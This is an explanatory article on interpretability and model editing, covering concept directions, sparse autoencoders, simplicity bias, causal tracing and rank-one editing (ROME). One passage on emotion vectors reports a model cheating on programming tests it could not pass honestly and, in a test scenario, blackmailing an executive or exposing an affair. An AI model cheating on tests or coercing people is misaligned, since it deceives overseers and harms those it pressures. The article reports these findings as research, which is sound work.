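# Intervening on concepts inside neural networks to control how they generalise

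## What it means to change a concept inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point at the start of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on network internals.

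People usually change a network's behaviour from outside, by giving it different examples or instructions. Researchers can also look for the part of its internal state that represents a concept, such as a city, a mood or the background of a photograph, and alter that part, the weights that produce it, or the training that shapes it. Much of the practical interest is in generalisation, meaning what a network does with inputs unlike its training examples.

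### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle".

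The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to the vector at each token position:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give to that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and compresses the result back to the original length. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of the longer vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities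 for the next token. For "Seattle" to be the most probable, information about the Space Needle has to move from the positions of its name to the position of "downtown", and only attention can move it there.

Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position an activation. Each layer adds to the stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can change one of them and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

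### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "A dog" is one example, and a unit that people have no word for might also qualify.

Individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and nothing in the architecture makes a single coordinate of the residual stream more meaningful than a mixture of coordinates. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are fixed mixtures of coordinates, much as north-east on a map is a mixture of north and east. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two neurons. Neither neuron cleanly represents one input, but rotating the plane of their activations by 20 degrees gives one axis for each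 input.

Suppose the unit vector v represents a concept and h is an activation vector. The dot product v · h measures how strongly h expresses the concept. Adding a positive multiple of v to h strengthens the concept. Replacing h with h − (v · h)v removes the concept without changing the part of h perpendicular to v.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show how to obtain such a direction in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each average. The result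 still reflected some features of the text unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main axes along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

The resulting vectors respond even to text that names no emotion. As the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking increases, the projection onto "afraid" rises and the projection onto "calm" falls, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Adding the vectors also changes behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

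Results like these support the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. An early form of the idea came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version fails, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, so it gives little assurance that a new concept, or a concept in a new model, will be a direction.

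Whether researchers can find a concept in a network also depends on how they define it. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered whether a stone was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers trained the classifiers to separate the current player's stones from the opponent's, because the network represented the board linearly in those terms.

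These methods need a concept to start from, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients, which pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers then label each dictionary vector by inspecting the texts on which it is most active.

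There is reason to be cautious about the labels, even though many look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built synthetic data with known features and found that three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. On activations from real models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they constrained the feature directions or activity patterns to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

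### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in every training photograph the waterbirds are on water and the landbirds on land. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss a milder version in which the background usually matches the bird. With a perfect match, at least four rules make no errors in training:

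| Answer "waterbird" if... | Waterbird on water (training) | Landbird on land (training) | Waterbird on land (new) | Landbird on water (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bird looks like a waterbird | yes | no | yes | no |
| the background is water | yes | no | no | yes |
| both hold | yes | no | no | no |
| either holds | yes | no | yes | yes |

The bird rule and the background rule first give different answers when the classifier sees a photograph of a duck on a lawn. The training data fits both rules equally well, so something other than that data must determine how the classifier labels the duck.

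Inductive bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, according to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and Desjardins. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), reviewing Mitchell's argument, explains that a learner that only repeats its training examples predicts nothing about new ones. It needs some bias to choose between generalisations that fit the examples equally well, so the word does not imply a fault here.

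A bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the classifier computes a score, w₁ × background + w₂ × bird, with a target of 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. In the training data, both features are 0 for landbirds on land. For waterbirds on water, the background feature is 3, because the background fills most of the picture, and the bird feature is 1. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in proportion to the features, so if both weights start at zero, it stops at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. A duck on a lawn then scores 0.1 and a landbird over a lake scores 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels both birds by their background.

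In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with real images. Each training picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object, and either half was enough to predict the label. A standard network relied only on the digit, so it did no better than chance (10%) on test pictures where only the photograph was informative. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions.

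The researchers then replaced the non-linear function that the network applies at each neuron. With the same ambiguous training pictures, one replacement made the network rely more on the photographs and another made it rely more on the digits. They had found each replacement using validation pictures in which only one half matched the label, so the information about which half to use still came from data, though not from the training set. Even with the replacement that favoured photographs, accuracy on them stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the simple features.

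More data does not necessarily help. Marty and colleagues model learning as compression, in which training settles on the rule with the smallest total number of bits, L + N × D. L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. If, for illustration, the bird rule needs 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule but saves 0.1 bits per example, training settles on it once there are more than 10,000 examples. When the two features always agree, the saving is zero, so on this account more data of the same kind will never produce the bird rule.

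A simple cue can interfere with learning the real signal even when the real signal predicts better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on a combination of inputs, while a simpler feature only correlates with the label. The simpler feature competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it. In the experiments of *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers showed a stronger simplicity bias than plain MLPs. They overfitted less on noisy data but had trouble learning complex, highly predictive features, even with a lot of data.

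### Three places to intervene

One way to change a concept inside a network is to edit the network's **activations while it runs**. The best-known public example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was publicly available for 24 hours. Researchers had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge by changing the model's internal activations, without adding an instruction or training the model further. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

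In the bird classifier, the corresponding step is to remove the background feature from every photograph's internal state, which in the calculation above leaves each waterbird with a score of 0.1 and each landbird with 0. Waterbirds now score higher than landbirds, as they should, but every score is below the cut-off, so the classifier labels them all landbirds unless someone also lowers the cut-off. If training had given the bird feature no weight, removing the background would leave no difference in score between the two kinds of bird. This kind of intervention can suppress one learned rule in favour of another, but removing a concept does not supply a rule that training never produced, and the effect lasts only as long as the intervention is applied.

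Meng and colleagues used rank-one model editing to change the weights of a single MLP layer in a trained language model so that it would place the Space Needle in Paris. The change persists without further intervention. In the toy classifier, an editor could simply set w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1, which replaces the background rule with the bird rule. Large networks have no such labelled weights, so the editor supplies one or a few desired answers and an algorithm looks for a change in the weights that produces them. Many different changes would produce the same answers. One might affect only a particular sentence about the Space Needle, another might also carry over to paraphrases, and a third might move other Seattle landmarks to Paris. As with the toy classifier's two rules, the supplied answers alone don't determine how the edit will generalise.

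**The training process.** A developer who knows that backgrounds are unreliable can act before the network has learned either rule. If the developer holds w₁ at zero throughout training, gradient descent raises w₂ to 1, and the duck on the lawn scores 1. The main attraction of intervening early is that the network learns the bird rule at full strength, whereas removing the background after training on the same photographs left only a weak one. In a large network, however, information about the background may reach the output by a route that the developer has not blocked. Constraints during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, have the same problem.

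### What a successful intervention leaves open

The emotion vectors are an encouraging example of an intervention that changes behaviour beyond the cases researchers used to fit it. They came from short stories, yet Anthropic reports that adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly, and that adding "calm" made it cheat less. The vectors also had effects that their designers did not plan. In one test scenario, the model acted as a company's email assistant and could blackmail an executive over an affair. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

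Successfully changing a model's behaviour by editing a concept does not by itself show that the network uses that concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to turn down a request. That direction may be one of several structures involved, and finding it does not show how the model normally comes to refuse. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders scored 0.73 when used to edit model behaviour, and the trained ones scored 0.72, so a good editing score was no evidence that the autoencoder had learned meaningful features. Researchers can also identify a mechanism correctly, confirm it by experiment and still fail to control the behaviour, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

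## Locating where a model recalls a fact, and whether the location matters

Someone editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris has to choose which weights to change. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them in 48 layers. The obvious plan is to find where the model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle and change the weights there. Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find that place.

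### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and researchers save the activation at every layer and token position.

In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the model still receives a request for a downtown, but it has lost much of the information about which landmark is meant and usually gives a wrong answer.

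The restored run starts from the same noisy input. The researchers overwrite the activation at one layer and position with its value from the clean run, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carries information that the model uses to produce the answer. Repeating the run for every layer and position maps where that information is.

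Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar prompt in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.301, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.300, about a third of the total.

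Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. For the Space Needle, that token is the final piece of "Needle". The effect at this earlier site was a new finding. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but this was expected because the model's prediction is computed from them.

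The researchers tested the two parts of a layer separately by restoring only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. One layer's output has little effect by itself, so they restored about ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also restored a clean activation while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their influence on the answer passes through the MLP layers above them. Activations in higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce a similar pattern.

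From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis. When the model processes the last token of a subject's name, MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output properties that the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. They tested the hypothesis with rank-one model editing (ROME), their method for editing a single layer, and took its success as support.

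### Comparing the two fact by fact

Individual facts differ widely from the averages. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Standard editing methods change its layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest tracing effect elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If facts are best edited where the model stores them, edits to a given layer should work best on the facts that tracing locates there.

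The researchers therefore calculated two numbers for each fact at each of nine layers. The first was the indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect, which is 0 if restoration does nothing and 1 if it fully recovers the original probability. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token position. The other number, the rewrite score, measures how far an edit raises the probability of a new, false answer:

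rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) / (1 − P before the edit)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful on the facts with the largest tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues fitted regressions across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

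On their own, the ROME figures would be fairly weak evidence that location is irrelevant. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and most of the variation between layers must come from the last one. But the researchers found the same lack of a relationship in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they scored edits by their effect on paraphrases and on similar subjects. They also found it for other kinds of edit, where success varied for more reasons than the choice of layer.

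### Bringing the edit closer to the trace

Inserting a false answer may be too different from recovering a true one, which is what causal tracing measures. To check this, Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem. One of their prompts was about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

| Editing problem | Input | What the edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | normal prompt | make "Sweden" more likely |
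| Tracing Reversal | normal prompt | make the model's answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact Erasure | normal prompt | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | normal prompt | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | prompt with noise on the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

For each problem, they used ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. An edit to five layers could cover exactly the layers that tracing had restored.

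Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average. This left far more variance unexplained than in the ROME experiment, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Probably the most surprising of these results is that knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped even with erasing it.

The link was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with 1.5% in other experiments. Fact Forcing is the closest match to causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and aim to raise the probability of the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, because changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference. The effect was statistically significant but too small to be useful, and there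 is little practical reason to make this kind of edit. Someone editing a model would still do better to ignore the trace and always pick an early-to-middle MLP layer.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 each add one unit to the residual stream in favour of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add ten units in favour of "Paris". The total now favours "Paris" by ten units to five, although the weights in layers 16 to 20 haven't changed. In this example, causal tracing could have correctly located the original fact in layers 16 to 20, and the edit at layer 6 would still succeed.

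Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give an example that fits this account, though it covers only one fact. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer to see where the answer emerged. "South" became the top token at layer 42 in the original model, but "Germany" was already on top at layer 24 in the edited one. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

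Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the override explanation. They note that later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, and cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages its performance. This makes it odd that a new fact can be inserted at so many different depths. Meng and colleagues had cited a study that found the opposite, that exchanging layers changes behaviour very little, to support their conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact.

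If edits work in many places, a successful edit is also poor evidence that the editor has found where the model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with truthfulness rather than individual facts. It started from an existing method that selects 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The method picks the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the selected heads worked much better than doing the same to random heads, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

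Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the selected set, which worked about as well as fine-tuning without restricting it to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. When several unrelated heads can each control a behaviour, a successful edit to one does not show that the behaviour is located there. The same reasoning weakens the support that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME, but it does not affect their tracing results.

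### Newer models and replies

Later work best supports one part of the original hypothesis, the importance of the last subject token. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced facts in a model that has no attention or MLP layers and carries information forward in a running state. Because noise can push a network into states that ordinary text never produces, they created the corrupted run by swapping in another subject instead, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played. Averaged over 400 facts, restoring the original states at the last subject token again had a strong effect in the early-to-middle layers. Rank-one edits worked across a wide range of those layers, much as Hase and colleagues had found in transformers.

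Sharma and colleagues speculated that reading from left to right causes this pattern, since a model can't identify the whole subject until the end of its name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides a test of this idea. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so the whole name is available to them at every position. Park and Jo still found the main effect at the same site, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. One of their models, LLaDA, was trained from scratch as a masked diffusion model, so it could not have inherited the pattern from a left-to-right model.

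The pattern therefore does not depend on left-to-right reading, though left-to-right reading may make it more pronounced. Even on facts that the models predicted with similar confidence, the peak in LLaDA was only 18 to 57% as high as in LLaMA-3, a left-to-right model of the same size.

The last subject token was also the best position for edits in every diffusion model tested. Causal tracing seems to be a useful guide to position, even though it is a poor guide to layer. The one mismatch was in a small model called DiffuGPT, where tracing pointed to the first subject token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last.

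How well tracing predicted the best layers to edit depended on the model. Park and Jo ranked groups of layers by average tracing effect and by average editing success. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, another diffusion model, where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effect had dropped. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps in editing that fact. An average over many facts can identify a layer that is good for editing in general without being informative about any single fact.

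The role of MLP layers is less certain in some newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models. Most of the GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early MLP effect. In Qwen-family models, restoring the outputs of early attention layers had a large effect too, and the researchers concluded that attention contributes more to recall there than the MLP layers do.

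Choe and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. When they restored an activation in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but kept the most important attention layers at their corrupted outputs, the benefit of restoration fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they did the same to the most important MLP layers. They argue that information can flow around a blocked attention layer. In support, they found that when they set the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers to zero, far fewer of the model's top predictions were words related to the subject. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in a larger Qwen model, but it was secondary.

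Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much an editor would gain from choosing a separate layer for each fact. They tried every layer in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. For most combinations of model and dataset, one fixed layer was nearly as good as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7% on CounterFact, the dataset of false facts that Hase and colleagues used, against 100% for the best layers. The gap was wider on a dataset of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0%. The good layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets.

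To find such a layer without trying them all, Datta and colleagues compute how each layer's weights would have to change to make the old answer more likely, and then do the same for the new answer. They take the dot product of these two gradients, add it up over a sample of facts and choose the layer with the highest total. On the biographies, the layer chosen this way scored 74.8% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 68.9% for the one chosen by causal tracing. Over several datasets and editing methods, the average advantage on a combined score was only about 2%. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, so it has some value for choosing one layer per model.

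Traces of individual facts may also be too unstable to guide an edit. Benz and colleagues found that rewording the Space Needle prompt moved the traced layer in GPT-2 XL from 18 to 14. Three wordings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. They tried only a handful of prompts, but if such shifts are typical, they would help explain why Hase and colleagues found so little relationship. A trace that moves several layers when the prompt is reworded is unlikely to predict the best layer for a particular edit.

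A more basic problem is that nobody has an independent record of where a trained model stores a fact, so comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data. Researchers can then compare the location a method identifies with the true one.

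The most direct reply to Hase and colleagues is that they tested the wrong kind of localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. The answer-producing components are easy to find because they have a strong direct effect on the output. But if an edit targets them, a question in a different format may still draw on the same knowledge by another route, and further training can repair the route that the edit broke. Edits to the lookup components were more robust.

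Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases, but these kept the subject's exact wording and asked for the same completion. Their results show that edits at many different layers can each change the answer to a prompt and to close variants of it. The results don't show whether edits at all these layers generalise equally well to questions that use the fact in a different form.

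## Writing a new fact into the weights

Once the layer and token position are chosen, there are still many ways to change the layer's millions of weights. Rank-one model editing (ROME) picks the change that makes the layer produce the new answer for the chosen subject while altering its outputs for everything else as little as possible.

### A layer as a memory

ROME changes only W, the matrix that compresses an MLP layer's expanded vector back to its original length. Meng and colleagues call W's input vector a key, k, and its output a value, v = Wk. At the last token of "The Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and they hypothesise that the value carries facts about it.

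The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the 1970s. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, applied it to networks that generate images. Suppose that all the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ...

then returns every value exactly, because multiplying it by k₁ gives v₁ and cancels the other terms. A matrix with n columns has room for only n such keys. To store more, the keys have to overlap, and the best available W is the one with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Here the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values.

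### Deriving the update

The editor has a new key k* for the Space Needle and a new value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix Ŵ should minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly.

Assume that the original W was already the best fit to the old keys and values. It then satisfies the standard condition for a least-squares solution, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ. To add the constraint, introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of v*, and look for the point where the derivative of

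½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

with respect to Ŵ is zero. This gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the condition for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵk* = v* gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns, and the denominator is a single number. The update is the product of a column and a row, so its rows are all multiples of one another and it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

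The old keys and values appear in the result only through W and C. Nobody has a list of the keys that GPT-2 XL "stored", so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text. They sample every kind of token, not only names, and need to do this only once per layer. The method doesn't require W to be a perfect memory, because minimising ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², the total change in the layer's outputs for existing keys, leads to the same formula.

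The formula also shows what happens to any other key k. Its output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every key therefore moves along the same line, towards the new fact or away from it, and only the amount differs. The fraction is 1 for k* itself and close to 1 for keys that nearly match it, as keys from other sentences about the Space Needle should. It may also be well above zero for a similar building.

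### A two-dimensional example

Let W be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns each key unchanged. Suppose the key (1, 0) occurs four times in ordinary text and the key (0, 1) occurs once, which makes C the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The editor wants k* = (1, 1) to return v* = (1, 3). The calculation runs as follows, with matrices written row by row:

C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

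Λ = ((1, 3) − (1, 1)) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]] = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]

Multiplying Ŵ by (1, 1) gives (1, 3), as required. The output shifts by 0.4 for the common key (1, 0) and by 1.6 for the rare key (0, 1).

If the editor used the identity matrix for C, both outputs would shift by 1. The new fact would be stored just as exactly, but the squared shifts over the five occurrences would add up to 5, compared with 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2 for the first edit. Using the covariance matrix for C makes the outputs for keys that are common in ordinary text change less, while the outputs for rare keys that overlap with k* change more.

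### Finding the key and the value

The key at "Needle" depends partly on the words before the name. ROME therefore has the model generate 20 short random texts, puts each one in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys. Without these prefixes, ROME's overall score in the main test described below fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding longer prefixes made almost no difference.

An average works because the key depends mostly on the subject. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct computed very similar activations for the same name in different prompt templates. This helps an edit carry over to paraphrases, since a reworded question about the Space Needle's location retrieves the same new value. But a question about its height also retrieves that value, so v* has to change the location while preserving the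 other facts about the Space Needle.

ROME finds v* by gradient descent on the value, leaving the weights alone. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the model and adjusts z to reduce the sum of two terms:

- the average of −log P("Paris") for the editing prompt after each of the random prefixes, which is small when "Paris" is likely
- the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions with and without z after "The Space Needle is a"

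The second term penalises what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, a change in what kind of thing the subject is. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

The penalty sometimes fails because one short prompt can't represent all the information the model stores about a subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated a sample in which Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

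The edit is also one-directional because it is tied to the subject's key. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because the key there comes from "Seattle". Changing the fact in both directions requires two edits.

### Evidence from image models

The rank-one rule was first tested on images, where anyone can see how far an edit spreads. Bau and colleagues edited a generator trained on photographs of churches. A user copied a spire, pasted it over a dome in one generated image and marked a few other domes to show where the change should apply. Image layers include further non-linear steps, so Λ had no exact formula, and the researchers searched for it while keeping the direction C⁻¹k* fixed.

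They compared this with less restricted ways of making the same edit. Across 10,000 generated images, the rank-one edit correctly changed 92% of dome pixels and scored 0.02 on a measure of unwanted change elsewhere in the picture. Training the same layer without restricting the direction changed 81% of dome pixels, with unwanted change of 0.29. Fine-tuning the whole generator changed 41%, with unwanted change of 0.36. The rank-one edit was less effective at making faces smile, producing smiles in 84% of images compared with 91% for the unrestricted layer, but its unwanted change was again far lower, at 0.04 compared with 0.30.

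An edit restricted to rank one can even work better than the method that produced its target image. Some generated images of churches had watermarks copied from stock photographs. In a sample of 1,000 images, switching off 30 neurons removed all the watermarks in the middle of the image but left 6 of the 26 at the bottom. Bau and colleagues then used one image that this method had cleaned successfully as the target for a rank-one edit. The edited generator produced no visible watermarks in either place.

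Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the rule to image classifiers, on a problem close to that of the duck on the lawn. They wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, so they took one photograph of a police van and pasted snow over the road. They took the key from the snowy version and the value from the original, so the edited layer processed snow as if it were road. The edit improved accuracy for several other kinds of vehicle, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The classifier needs snow to recognise some images correctly, but the edit caused errors on only 3 of 246 test images that contained snow.

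In a larger set of tests, both methods corrected errors on the class that supplied the examples. On other classes, the edits often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. The researchers chose the layer and other settings for both methods using validation images that included those other classes, so the generalisation did not depend on the single example alone.

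ROME applied an idea from image models to text models. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) then adapted ROME to teach image generators new visual concepts.

### Fine-tuning and learned editors

The obvious alternative to ROME is to fine-tune one layer on the new fact. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δkᵀ, where k is the key and δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A plain gradient step therefore changes W along the key, as in the example with C set to the identity, and does nothing to limit changes to the layer's output for common keys. It also adds a similar term for every other token in the prompt. Words such as "is in downtown" occur in questions about many landmarks, so these terms probably cause unwanted changes.

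Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, to 0.0005 in Meng and colleagues' version for GPT-2 XL. But a small change in weights can still have a large effect on the layer's output for a common key. ROME instead measures the size of a change by how much it alters the layer's outputs on ordinary text.

A third option is to learn from examples how edits should generalise. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better update. If k and δ each have 10,000 entries, the full gradient has 100 million, so MEND works with the two vectors' 20,000 entries instead. Its networks output a new pair of vectors, whose product becomes the change to the weights. Before training, the networks return their inputs unchanged, so MEND starts out as ordinary fine-tuning.

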